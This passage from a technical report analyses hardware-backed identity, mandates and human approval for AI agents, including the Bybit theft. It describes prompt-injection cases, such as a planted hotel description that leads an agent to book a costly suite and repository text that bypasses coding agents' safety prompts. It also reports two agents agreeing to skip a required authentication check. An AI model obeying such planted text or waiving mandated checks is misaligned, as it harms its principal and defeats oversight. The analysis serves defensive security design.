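Suppose a hotel receives a booking from an agent that says it acts for Maria. Hardware-rooted identity must provide eight guarantees against the attacks described so far, each of which prevents a failure that the others would allow.

1. Nobody can copy the agent's key. Otherwise a thief can impersonate the agent from any computer, as with the tokens stolen through Nx. The protection must be "enforced, not asserted", according to Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026), in *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, because a service cannot distinguish a working copy from the original.
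2. Each proof is fresh and tied to one destination. Without this, a dishonest shop could record a proof meant for itself and present it to the hotel.
3. Only known software can use the key. If any program on the machine can request a signature, malware doesn't need to copy the key to book rooms with it.
4. The agent's authority traces to a named principal and a limited mandate. A hotel without this evidence knows that a genuine agent wants a room, but not whether Maria agreed to pay for it.
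5. Delegation only narrows authority. Otherwise the least trustworthy helper in a chain could get permission to book when its task was only to compare prices.
6. Revocation works quickly. Keys that nobody can copy tend to last longer, so without quick revocation an agent whose job has ended could keep its access for months.
7. Actions leave a record that the agent cannot rewrite. Otherwise a misled agent, or an intruder controlling it, could delete the evidence that Maria needs to dispute the charge.
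8. Verification does not expose the owner to tracking. If the agent proves itself with the same hardware key everywhere, the hotel, a pharmacy and a bank can combine their records about Maria.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also requires traceable actions, an audit record, and delegation that can only narrow the authority passed on. According to the paper, these are among the easier requirements to express in formal mathematics. Narrowing, for example, is a known property of capability systems such as the one Hardy proposed after the Tymshare incident.

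Some of the guarantees conflict. A single long-lasting key makes an agent's actions easy to audit but also easy to track. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues accept this trade-off for company software, where traceability is usually desirable, but it is harder to accept for a consumer's shopping agent.

### From registration to a signed request

The Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026, addresses all eight guarantees but provides some only in part. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements of speed, ease of use or deployment.

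The design divides the agent's machine into three parts. The *agent* is the model and every program it starts, and the design treats all of it as untrusted. The *runtime* launches the agent and controls its network connections. The *authenticator* is a separate program, the only one that can use the keys in the secure hardware, and it checks mandates before it signs anything.

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to propose changes to one repository on GitHub, and GitHub supports the design. The agent first has to register:

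1. The runtime asks GitHub to register the agent, and GitHub returns a random number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair in the hardware for use with GitHub only, and produces an attestation that includes the random number.
3. The authenticator presents a draft mandate in plain language. It identifies the agent's key and lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date. It also sets the minimum hardware protection and states whether the agent may delegate.
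4. The developer signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, on the computer or a phone. The passkey signs the mandate's fingerprint in place of a login challenge, so existing passkeys work unchanged.
5. GitHub checks the attestation, the signature and the mandate. It then stores the agent's public key as a separate login that the developer can revoke without affecting any other.

When the agent later wants to propose a change, the model chooses the action but cannot choose the destination of the signature. The runtime takes the destination from the live encrypted connection, much as a browser does for a person's passkey. The authenticator checks that the mandate permits this action at this address. If the action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the developer's phone. The hardware then signs

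*A* = (*site*, *n*, *id*, H(*M*), *L*, *c*, *action*, *flags*).

Here *site* is the destination, *n* is GitHub's fresh challenge, *id* identifies the agent's credential, H(*M*) is the mandate's fingerprint, *L* is the level of hardware protection and *c* is a counter. The flags show whether the action is within the mandate and whether a person approved that specific action. GitHub checks each part against its own records, then uses DPoP to issue a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

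If planted text sends the agent to a fake GitHub page, the runtime gives the authenticator the fake page's address, and the authenticator finds no key for it. The fake page also can't reuse a signature made for the real site, because that signature is tied to GitHub and a single-use challenge. But planted text can still lead the agent to do something harmful on GitHub that the mandate allows.

### Levels of protection and the counter

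Manufacturers report hardware protection in different formats, so the authenticator translates their evidence into one of four assurance levels. A service can then set a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval".

| Level | Where the key is | What the service learns about the agent's software |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software | Nothing from hardware |
| AL1 | The system's key store without hardware isolation, or a cloud provider's identity service | Nothing from hardware |
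| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | The key is protected, but the software using it is not isolated |
| AL3 | A TEE that also isolates the agent's code | The hardware has measured the runtime |

A developer's laptop would typically reach AL2, well short of AL3. On most desktop systems, the hardware can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator therefore signs only for programs it started itself, which it identifies by tracing which program launched which. Ganesan points out that this is a software check that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat. At AL2 the first guarantee holds, but the third depends on the operating system. Even AL3 covers the third guarantee only for what is measured, and Ganesan requires measuring the runtime, not the model.

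The counter lets GitHub detect copied keys. Suppose a thief copies a software key and its counter just after the agent has signed request 41. The agent then signs requests 42 and 43. If the thief now sends a request numbered 42, GitHub has already seen 43, so it rejects the request and revokes the credential. If the thief acts before the agent does, GitHub accepts the fraudulent request 42 and detects the copy only when the agent also uses 42. Genuine requests must also arrive in order, because two that arrive out of order would look like a clone.

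A key in a physical chip should never need this check, but other keys may. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues warn that a virtual TPM, which a cloud provider simulates in software, can be copied along with the virtual machine that contains it. The copy has the same key, unless the provider ties the virtual TPM to one running instance and prevents anyone from restoring it to an earlier state.

### Delegation, revocation and records

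In Ganesan's design, an agent can delegate to a helper only if its mandate allows delegation. The helper's mandate must follow the subset rule for narrowing grants and cannot lower the required assurance level, and the helper needs its own attested key. When a task moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key and a narrower mandate, so the laptop's key never leaves its chip.

If a company's login provider announces through the Shared Signals Framework that it has withdrawn an agent's access, the authenticator destroys the agent's keys. This works even if the service the agent logs in to (the relying party) doesn't receive the message, though access tokens already issued remain valid until they expire. An attacker who has taken over the machine could stop the authenticator from acting on the message, so the service should subscribe to these messages too.

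The authenticator also writes a record each time it signs or refuses an action. Every record includes a fingerprint of the one before:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *record*ᵢ).

Each signed request includes the latest fingerprint, which the receiving service keeps. If somebody later deletes record 12, the remaining chain no longer matches the fingerprints that GitHub and other services hold. An administrator can stop the authenticator, but this leaves a gap in its regular signed status messages. The record directly covers only actions that need a credential. For others, such as editing a local file, it contains only what the runtime reports.

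### Its judgement on five incidents

Ganesan assesses how the design would have fared in five past incidents. Four appear earlier in this report. The fifth is a group of exploits against coding agents, in which attackers stole tokens using specially written branch names (labels for versions of code) or bypassed safety prompts using settings files in a repository.

| Incident | Ganesan's judgement | Reason |
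|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP leak, 2025 | Contained | The mandate limits the agent to named repositories |
| Comment and Control, 2026 | Blocked | The agent's environment contains no keys that it could post |
| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | Contained | Text in a repository can't disable checks that run outside the agent |
| Nx, 2025 | Blocked | The disk contains no credentials, and software can't read the hardware keys |
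| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025–2026 | Blocked | Each publication needs a person's approval, and the keys don't work elsewhere |

These judgements are based on incident reports, not tests. The GitHub verdict is convincing if the developer writes a narrow mandate, but a mandate that covers every repository would have allowed the leak. The Nx verdict depends on developers having moved all their credentials into hardware. The malware searched whole machines, so it could still have stolen any API key that a developer kept outside hardware for some other purpose. A worm could also get past the approval step by changing a package shortly before a planned release, because the developer would be approving a release they wanted.

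*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) tests part of this idea on a real chip. Its system signs for agents with an Infineon TPM, and the tests included AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. A cold start with the chip took about 1.3 seconds, which is acceptable for publishing a package but slow for an agent that makes many short connections.

### Proving the approved model: PTV

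A hospital may want evidence that an approved model produced a diagnosis, without seeing another institution's patient records. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes a protocol for such cases. The relying party, here the hospital, sends a random number. The agent answers with either ordinary hardware evidence or a zero-knowledge proof, for example that the fingerprint of its configuration matches a registered value. The draft recommends accepting an answer for at most five minutes. In a prototype, generating a proof took about 187 milliseconds and checking it took less than five milliseconds.

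The draft aims to show that an agent is running an authorized model and policy, but it acknowledges that PTV does not detect prompt injection, or replacement or fine-tuning of the model after registration. A proof about a stored fingerprint shows only that the fingerprint is correct. To show that the matching model is producing the answers, the hardware would have to measure the model when it loads, and the draft doesn't specify how. Damodaran warns that a valid proof from an agent whose behaviour has drifted is a false signal, so a hospital would need other checks before acting on the agent's diagnosis.

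### Keys that stop working: condition-bounded credentials

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues at the security company WinMagic want a key to work only while certain conditions hold. A company might require that its agent's machine has started approved software and that the user is present. If a condition fails, the hardware stops using the key, and the agent can't complete its next login. The service doesn't need to receive a revocation message, so this also works when the machine is offline.

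The verifier confirms that a trusted authority has approved the agent, that the caller currently has the key, that the hardware restricts the key to the agreed conditions, and that the evidence is recent. It must reject the request if it cannot confirm all four.

With this method, a failed condition blocks the next use of the key but doesn't close a connection that is already open. An agent that connected at 09:00 could stay connected after its user left at 09:30, unless the service limits how long connections last. If Maria's employer only reduces what her agent may do, the machine's condition doesn't change, so the service still needs a message about her agent's new permissions.

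The draft covers authentication only and leaves permissions to other systems. It is intended for long-running machines, not for programs that start and stop within milliseconds. A companion draft, Nikitin and O'Leary's *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP* (August 2026), applies the same kind of key to OAuth logins.

### Attesting everything that shapes the agent

In a cloud service, different parties may run the server, make the model and develop the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built for this case. Its core, the Trusted Agent Platform, runs many agents inside one virtual machine that the processor protects from the cloud company. The platform extends this protection to the graphics processor (GPU), where the model runs.

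The user sends a random number before any other data. The processor signs a report that contains this number, a fingerprint of the GPU's attestation report and a fingerprint of a public key. The user and the platform then use that key to set up an encrypted channel. After each task, the user receives another report that covers the agent's code, the model and any add-ons to it, the policy, the input and the result. The platform measures the unchanging parts once and reuses those measurements.

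The reuse matters because measuring is slow. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while the input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Once the agent was running, each step of a task took 36% longer on average than it did for agents in ordinary containers.

A policy engine outside the agent checks every call to a tool or another agent. A policy can allow the agent to buy one guitar but block the purchase of a second, even if planted text says that guitars always come in pairs. The engine records its decisions in a log that reveals later changes to the entries.

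Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that if a user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof covers the protocol and assumes that the hardware attestation works. Omega's design uses privilege levels in the processor to keep agents away from the policy engine and the log, but the prototype doesn't implement these levels, and the tests ran without the measured start-up. The tests therefore show how the prototype performs, but not whether it isolates agents from their supervisor.

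### The four designs compared

| Guarantee | Agent Authenticator | PTV | Condition-bounded credentials | Trusted Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy the key | At AL2 and AL3 | Recommends a TPM or similar chip | Required | Keeps session keys in protected memory |
| Fresh proof for one destination | Yes, with the address from the runtime | Fresh; naming the recipient is optional | Yes, within one encrypted connection | Yes, between the user and the platform |
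| Known software | The runtime, at AL3 | Registered model and policy, but not later changes | Whatever the conditions require | Agent, model, add-ons and policy |
| Named principal and mandate | Mandate signed with a passkey | Left to another protocol | Can require the user's presence; leaves the mandate to others | User's policy for each task |
| Delegation only narrows | Yes | Left to another protocol | Left to another protocol | Policy limits which agents may communicate, with no subset rule |
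| Quick revocation | Destroys keys after a signal | Service can demand a new proof each time | Immediate for local conditions at the next login; otherwise needs a signal | No mechanism described |
| Record the agent can't rewrite | Chained record, partly held by services | Left to another protocol | Not included | Log outside the agent |
| No tracking | Partial: separate keys and general levels | Proof can hide details, but the reply names the agent | Accepts tracking as a trade-off | Not addressed |

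The Agent Authenticator covers the most rows, but it has not been built. The Trusted Agent Platform has the best experimental support, but it mainly gives the user evidence about an agent in the cloud. The hotel needs evidence about Maria and her mandate, which the platform isn't designed to provide. The Authenticator and the platform could work together, since AL3 calls for an environment much like the one Bodea and colleagues built. PTV and condition-bounded credentials deliberately solve smaller problems and would need other systems for permissions and records.

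None of the four fully prevents tracking. Ganesan uses a separate key for each service so that two services can't match public keys, but the hardware attestation behind those keys may still link them. A stronger method would let an agent prove its protection level anonymously, but Ganesan leaves that to future work.

### Attesting what an agent can do

The measurement *m* normally describes the code that was initially loaded. An agent can gain abilities later without any change to that code, for example by connecting to a new MCP server. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is certified to write and test code and then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its key and certificate remain valid, and existing systems raise no alert. A TEE doesn't solve this, because the approved program is still running unchanged.

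*Capability attestation* would let a service check what the agent can do as well as which program it runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attestation broadly enough to include a model's version, its permissions and the limits of its abilities. Zhou's method puts a fingerprint of the complete tool list in the agent's certificate. If *T*₀ is the approved list and *T* the current one, the service grants access only if

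H(*T*) = H(*T*₀).

Each entry in the tool list *T* contains a tool's name, version, permissions and a fingerprint of its code. Adding a browser changes H(*T*), and the agent loses access until somebody approves the new list. Conversations and memories are not part of *T*, so ordinary use doesn't change H(*T*). The basic check takes about 97 microseconds. A slower version takes 13.8 milliseconds but lets the agent prove facts about its tools without revealing the whole list, which a company may want to hide from competitors.

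If a tool runs elsewhere and its code isn't public, the fingerprint covers only its description, so the tool's operator could change what the tool does without changing H(*T*). The service also has to learn *T* from a source it trusts. If the agent's own machine supplies the list, an attacker who controls that machine can leave out the browser.

Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the set of tools when a session starts and including it in the hardware's measurement. One report would then show both the program and its tools, and the agent could not add any until the next session. They present this as a research direction. They also note that a tool that reads files and one that sends email may each be harmless and properly attested, but together they can leak a confidential document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes limiting what someone can infer from combined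 tool outputs as the hardest of its seven requirements to formalise. Software can track which sources contributed to an answer, but not what the answer reveals.

A service may also want to verify the model without special hardware. Zhou proposes rerunning recorded requests on the approved model and comparing the answers. If a substitute model gives a detectably different answer in a fraction ε of cases, it passes *n* random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Requiring this probability to be at least α gives

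ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

With α = 5% and *n* = 300, a substitute that passes every check differs in at most about 1% of cases. The method works less well for models that answer the same request differently each time, and Zhou found that the amount of variation differed by a factor of 5.8 among nine models. The method also detects a substitute only afterward, when the agent may already have made a payment.

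*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) ties a model to a private key by computing the model's weights from it. A blockchain checks this connection at every step and rejects other weights. This removes the need to trust hardware for the connection, but anyone who copies the key can recreate the model. The demonstration used only 416 effectively random weights. A language model has to learn its weights from data, so its developer could not generate them from a key.

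Even a complete list of an agent's code, model and tools isn't enough to predict what it will do. Kurtz and Krawiecka explain that when a program follows a fixed path, attesting the program also attests its behaviour, but an agent's path depends on what it reads and how the model responds. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes attesting actions. Its system, designed for agents on supercomputers, checks whether an agent's actions stayed within the limits of its authorized job. Like a spending rule, this check catches only actions that the limits forbid.

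Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe an experiment in which two agents had instructions to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, even though they had working credentials. Because a model can treat such a rule as negotiable, ordinary code outside the model has to request the attestation, verify it and refuse the connection if verification fails.

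## Having a person confirm on a separate device

Attestation can show which program is using a key, but not whether the key's owner wants a particular payment. The most direct way to find out is to ask the owner on a device that the agent cannot operate. The agent prepares the action, and the device shows it to the owner and signs it only after the owner presses a button.

### One approval, step by step

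Ledger's developer documentation describes one such system, Agent Intent, for agents that run on a remote machine. An *intent* is a structured request for an action. Suppose the owner has asked an agent to swap $200 of a dollar-backed cryptocurrency for bitcoin every Friday.

1. The owner registers the agent with the signing device. The agent can now send requests to the owner's queue, but it never gets the wallet key.
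2. On Friday the agent drafts the swap and puts it in the queue. No money moves yet.
3. The owner opens the request when convenient, and the transaction goes to the device's secure element.
4. The secure element drives the screen directly, so malicious software on the owner's computer can't change what the screen shows. The owner reads the amount, the currencies and the destination.
5. If these are right, the owner presses the button. The chip computes *s* = Sign(private key, *tx*), where *tx* is the whole transaction, including a serial number that the network accepts only once.

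Changing the amount or the recipient afterward invalidates *s*, and the serial number prevents a second use. The approval therefore covers one transaction, unless that transaction grants an allowance.

The screen accurately shows what the key will sign, but the owner still has to know what it should show. In the memory attack on ElizaOS, Bob would have seen Melissa's address on the device. To recognise it as wrong, he would have needed the right address from a source other than the agent.

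Waiting for a person to confirm also delays transactions. In another of Ledger's examples, an agent drafts a purchase of Ether as soon as its price falls 10% in a day. If the owner is asleep, the price may recover before they approve the purchase.

### Ledger's plan and what it has released

In April, Ledger published a plan for 2026 that includes a *hardware security module* (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that holds keys on a company's servers and can apply fixed rules before it signs.

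| Part of the plan | Planned for | What it should do | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device Management Kit | Already available in April | Lets developers add approval on a Ledger device to their own software | Released |
| Skills and command-line tools | April–June | Let agents check balances and draft transactions | Released on 16 July |
| Agent identity | April–June | Gives each agent an identity and wallet tied to Ledger hardware | Missing from the July release; owners can register agents for Agent Intent |
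| Agent intents | July–September | Queues an agent's proposals for approval | Documented, in early development |
| Agent policies | July–September | Has an HSM approve actions within set limits and send the rest to the owner | No release documented |
| Proof of human | October–December | Shows that a person stands behind an action | No release documented |

Ledger Agent Stack, released in July, was the first part of the plan, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that identity, policies and proof of human would follow. With the tools Ledger now documents, every transaction needs a button press. An owner who wants the agent to spend $500 a day unattended needs the planned policies or another company's product.

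Ledger's plan describes its proof of human as evidence that a real, unique individual is behind an agent, which would stop one person from posing as many. Ledger's guide to agent security describes it as evidence that a person holding a particular device confirmed a particular action. A button press can support only the second claim, because one person can buy two devices. Ledger's Ian Rogers told Craig, in *Ledger now has a chief human agency officer*, that each proof would confirm a "unique, verified individual" without biometric data. To establish uniqueness, Ledger would need another check besides the button press.

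MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, has built the approval step into a product. Its agents can propose trades, rebalance a portfolio or move funds between blockchains, while the keys stay on the user's Ledger device. Users verify and sign every transaction on that device, according to MoonPay's announcement in FF News. This shows that the design works as a product, but neither MoonPay nor Ledger has reported how often users refuse a proposal or catch a bad one.

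The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* reports that developers can also use Ledger's devices to encrypt API keys and to log in to services such as GitHub and npm. Encryption protects an API key only until the owner unlocks it for the agent.

### Whether software alone is enough

In *You Can't Secure an AI Agent with Software*, an interview with Bronsdon (2026), Ledger's chief technology officer, Charles Guillemet, explains why the company claims that software alone cannot secure agents. He considers a system secure when breaking it costs more than the attacker can gain. He says AI is pushing the cost of finding flaws toward zero, and an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to close them all. Agents are also unpredictable, and ordinary language is ambiguous, so an agent may do something its owner did not intend.

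Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) argues that an attacker may be able to alter what the owner sees when approving a payment on a phone or laptop, because these devices also run browsers and messaging apps and may run malware. It also argues that an agent's identity can show an investigator which agent made a request but not who instructed it, just as a card number identifies an account but not the person using it.

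The strongest reply is that much of the protection comes from the rule that limits the agent, rather than from the hardware. An unpredictable agent needs a predictable check on its proposals, and ordinary code can provide one. A smart contract that caps spending at $100 enforces the cap even if an attacker controls the agent's machine. Guillemet's own design relies on a program that compares each proposal with a policy, and uses hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that the program ran correctly.

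Guillemet, Ledger's technology chief, also accepts software controls for low-value assets, so even he doesn't hold that every agent needs a hardware signer. For assets worth more, his scale has three higher levels: hardware that signs automatically, hardware with a screen, and several people who each approve on such a screen.

Ledger's claim is sound in a narrower form. If an attacker controls the owner's computer, the owner can't rely on its screen to see what they are about to sign, but they can rely on a separate device's screen. This helps only if the owner reads and understands what is shown. SiliconANGLE reports that Ledger also cited human error as the root of about 60% of breaches, which is an odd figure to use in support of a safeguard that depends on a person checking correctly.

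### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025, even though several people had to approve each transfer on separate devices. Attackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took 401,347 Ether and some related tokens from its *cold wallet*, which holds reserves away from daily trading. The wallet was a smart contract made by the company Safe, and each payment needed signatures from at least three people. According to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, the signers that day were Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives.

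The attackers first took over the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to change the code of Safe's website. The best account of what followed comes from Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, who examined the altered code:

1. The code did nothing unusual until a Bybit signer opened a transaction from the cold wallet.
2. It saved the real transaction and sent a different one to the signer's wallet for approval.
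3. After the signer approved, it put the real transaction's details back and attached the signature for the false one. The next signer therefore also saw a routine transfer on the website.
4. With three signatures, the attackers submitted the false transaction themselves. It replaced the program that controlled the cold wallet with their own.
5. They used the new program to empty the wallet.

The keys never left the signers' devices, and each signature was valid. Bybit reported that two outside forensic firms found no sign that anyone had broken into its own systems.

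Zhou checked the transaction mostly on the computer. He said on a livestream that he had confirmed the web address and compared the destination with Bybit's own wallet, according to Benzinga's *Bybit Founder Says $1.4B ETH Hack May Stem From Safe Wallet Compromise*. Both looked right because the attackers controlled the page. His Ledger device showed a block of code instead of a clear destination, and CriptoNoticias quotes him as saying that he checked it, but "not completely in detail" (in translation). However, CertiK, a blockchain-security company, reports from the same livestream that Zhou did not verify the data on the device at all.

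No published image shows the three signers' device screens, but Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such devices would have displayed. Some could show the transaction as a list of labelled fields, using the EIP-712 standard. Others allowed only a *blind signature*, where the signer approves a fingerprint of data they can't read. The fields would have differed as follows.

| Field | Routine transfer | Transaction the executives signed |
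|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's own wallet | The attackers' contract |
| Amount | About 13,000 Ether | 0 |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegate call |
| Data | Empty | A coded instruction named "transfer" |

A *delegate call* runs another contract's code with full power over the wallet. An expert comparing every field would have noticed the 1 and the missing amount. But Bybit had made a similar delegate call in January to move another token, so even an expert might have accepted this one.

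Cyfrin Updraft, a training site for blockchain developers, treats Zhou's incomplete check as the decisive failure. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) instead concludes that the signers could not see what they were signing. The second view fits the evidence better, because three people made the same mistake and CertiK describes a similar theft four months earlier, of about $50 million from Radiant Capital, in which staff reviewed the website and simulated the transaction and noticed nothing wrong. A control is badly designed if it fails whenever a busy executive can't interpret a block of code.

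An agent could mislead its owner the same way Safe's website misled its users. If the agent writes "paying your hosting bill" on the computer and the device shows a block of code, the owner will probably believe the agent.

### What readable signing would have changed

A newer standard, EIP-7730, lets the developer of a smart contract supply a file that tells signing devices how to describe the contract's transactions. In an example from Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), a device without the file might show an amount of 500000000000000000 and a deadline of 1715157000. With the file, it shows an offer to swap 0.5 Ether for at least 800 units of a dollar-backed currency, valid until a stated date and time.

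At Bybit, a plain description of the amount and destination would have given the signers a good chance of noticing the attack. They expected to send 13,000 Ether to their own wallet, and the screen would have shown 0 Ether going to an unfamiliar address. The screen also needed to warn that the transaction would give unknown code control of the wallet, because a simple translation of the code might have read "transfer 0 tokens". The attackers had named their instruction "transfer", which CertiK thinks they did to avoid suspicion.

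Readable signing also moves some trust to whoever writes the descriptions. Trail of Bits reports that Ledger's security team reviews each description file for misleading wording before adding it to the registry, which Ledger planned to pass to a foundation. An attacker's new contract would have no approved file, so a device could refuse to sign. If the device falls back on blind signing, the attacker only has to use a contract that isn't in the registry. Ledger announced that its Ethereum app would stop accepting the blind form of EIP-712 in September 2026, 19 months after the theft.

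Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) claims that a similar attack would not be possible with its product for companies. In that product, an HSM holds the keys, interprets each transaction and sends the details over an encrypted connection to every approver's device. It also accepts only listed recipients. The claim is plausible for this attack, since the false transaction's destination would not have been on the list, but checking recipients against a list doesn't require a separate screen. Rivas and colleagues suggest that either an internal service checking transactions against fixed policies or a simpler contract without delegate calls might have prevented the theft.

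### How often people say yes

Checking a transaction properly takes effort even when the screen is readable. Trail of Bits estimates that a rigorous check across separate devices takes several minutes, and doubts that many users do it routinely. An agent can propose transactions much faster than a person can check them this way.

The best data on agents' permission requests comes from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. In February, it had reported that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Liu and colleagues saw a far higher share on their decoy routers.

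The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the owner wants all the others, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to plant harmful proposals and count how many users refuse them. The growth in unattended sessions is better evidence of fatigue, although some of it may reflect justified trust in the agent. Neither figure applies directly to payments, because pressing a button on a separate device takes more effort than clicking on a laptop, and the owner has more to lose.

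An owner can reduce the number of requests by requiring confirmation only for payments above a threshold. Suppose a company's agent makes 120 payments a day (90 of $2, 28 of $50 and two of $500) and each careful check takes three minutes.

| | Approval above $10 | Approval above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 30 | 2 |
| Time for careful checks | 90 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Ordinary spending without approval | $180 | $1,580 |

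A threshold alone doesn't limit the loss, because a misled agent can make many payments just below it. The company also needs a daily cap on unapproved spending, and the last row gives the lowest cap that doesn't interrupt ordinary work. With those caps, raising the threshold from $10 to $200 saves 84 minutes a day but raises the amount that could be lost each day without approval from $180 to $1,580. If the company chose the $200 threshold with a $500 cap, the agent would reach the cap about a third of the way through the day's work, and a person would have to approve roughly 80 more payments.

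This calculation makes the low threshold look safer because it assumes the owner reads every request. Few people will spend 90 minutes a day approving $50 payments. If the owner starts approving requests without reading them, an attacker may get a $5,000 payment through more easily among 30 requests than among two.

### Approving the rules once

Instead of approving each payment, the owner can approve a mandate. The owner can take ten minutes to read its rules, since this happens only once. But the mandate covers payments that don't exist yet, so the screen can't show their exact prices or, if the rules allow new suppliers, who will receive the money. A mistake in the rules can therefore affect every payment, not just one, until somebody cancels the mandate.

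Ledger's planned policies combine both methods. According to *Don't Give the Agent the Keys*, Ledger's product for companies already does this for payments made by people. For example, it can require approval from three of five approvers, one of whom must be the chief financial officer.

In such a system, attackers gain the most from getting a rule change approved. The Bybit executives thought they were approving a payment, but they approved a new program for deciding who could make payments. Rule changes should therefore look different from payments when an agent's owner reviews them, and should have stricter conditions for approval, such as a second person's consent or a day's delay.

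The FIDO Alliance is working on standards for how agents authenticate and pay. Its payments work includes AP2, which is still at version 0.2, so companies that adopt it now should expect changes.

AP2 requires a screen controlled by ordinary code, but not a separate device, so customers will often approve on a phone or laptop. That fails Ledger's test for an important transaction. A passkey also doesn't display what it signs. In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the passkey signs only the mandate's fingerprint, and other software has to show the text. If an attacker controls that software, the customer could read one mandate and sign another, as the Bybit executives did. A phone is probably good enough for a $199 pair of shoes that the customer can dispute with a bank, but the device that signs a mandate over a company's cryptocurrency reserves should also show the text.

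## Where hardware guarantees end

At Bybit, the signing devices kept their keys safe but still signed the transaction that enabled the theft. An agent's hardware has the same limit. A chip can prove that its key signed a message, and attestation can prove which program a machine loaded, but neither can prove that the principal gave the instruction behind the message.

### An attested agent reads a malicious page

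Suppose Maria signs a mandate that lets her agent spend up to $400 to book one room for a conference, on one booking site, before Friday. The agent runs in a TEE, and its key stays in hardware.

1. The agent reads the hotel descriptions on the site. One hotel's owner has planted a sentence there, which tells booking agents that the conference has moved and that guests must take this hotel's non-refundable suite.
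2. The model accepts this and proposes to book the suite for $390.
3. The authenticator checks the mandate. The site is the permitted one, the price is below $400, and it is only Wednesday.
4. The hardware signs the request, together with the site's fresh challenge.
5. The site checks the signature, the attestation and the mandate. All are valid, so it charges Maria's card.

| Guarantee | What happened |
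|---|---|
| Nobody can copy the key | Held |
| Fresh proof for one destination | Held |
| Only known software uses the key | Held; the approved agent made the request |
| Named principal and limited mandate | Held; Maria had signed the limits |
| Delegation only narrows | Not involved, since the agent had no helper |
| Quick revocation | Available, but nobody knew there was a reason to use it |
| A record the agent can't rewrite | Held; it shows a valid booking |
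| No tracking | Unaffected |
| Maria wanted this suite | Never offered |
| The hotel's description was true | Never offered |
| The model ignores strangers' instructions | Never offered |

A better attestation report would not have prevented this. The site's decision depends on the challenge *n*, the measurement *m* of the software and the agent's public key *pk*. The agent's action also depends on *x*, the text it reads while working. Since *x* is not part of *m*, a genuine description and a planted one produce equally valid evidence. Bodea's Trusted Agent Platform includes a task's input in its report, which could help an investigator find the planted sentence. But a hardware signature on that sentence only shows that the agent received it, and can't establish whether the agent should have obeyed it.

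Xie and colleagues write that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". They add that a measurement identifies known-good code only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. An auditor can do this for their sealed router, whose code is short. Nobody can audit a language model's weights this way, so a measurement can identify the model but can't predict how it will respond to a particular page.

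Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among five gaps that they think engineering effort alone won't close. A narrower mandate would have closed much of this gap for Maria. If she had named three acceptable hotels and required free cancellation, the booking would have failed at step 3. But she would then have done much of the choosing that she wanted the agent to do.

### Using a key without copying it

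In the hotel example, the approved agent made the request. On an ordinary laptop, even that is hard to prove, because most desktop systems can't show the chip which program requested a signature. Malicious code can't copy the key, but it may still get the chip to sign with it.

| | Malware copies a software key | Malware uses a key in a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Where the thief can sign | On any computer | Only through the infected machine |
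| When | Until the key expires or someone revokes it | While the machine is on and the malware is running |
| After the owner removes the malware | The copy still works | The thief can no longer sign |
| Who else can use it | Anyone who gets a copy | Only people with access to the infected machine |

Suppose a mandate permits $500 a day for 90 days, and malware runs on the laptop for the first three days before the owner removes it. If the malware could use the key but not copy it, the loss is at most $1,500. If the malware copied the key and the owner never revokes it, the loss can reach $45,000. An owner who revokes the key on the third day loses at most $1,500 either way. Hardware therefore helps most when the owner doesn't notice a theft or is slow to respond, as with the Nx tokens that still worked a day later.

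Hardware helps much less if the key controls an entire wallet. One signature can send everything to the thief within seconds, even if the thief never had a copy of the key. The counter in the Agent Authenticator doesn't expose this misuse, because the chip increases it for the malware's requests just as it does for the agent's, so the service detects no sign of a clone.

Malware may also collect signatures for later use. With DPoP, the program that requests a signature normally supplies the message's timestamp, so malware could have the chip sign messages dated an hour ahead. It could then send them from another computer with a stolen token, if the token is still valid. A service can prevent this by requiring each message to include a random number that the service recently issued.

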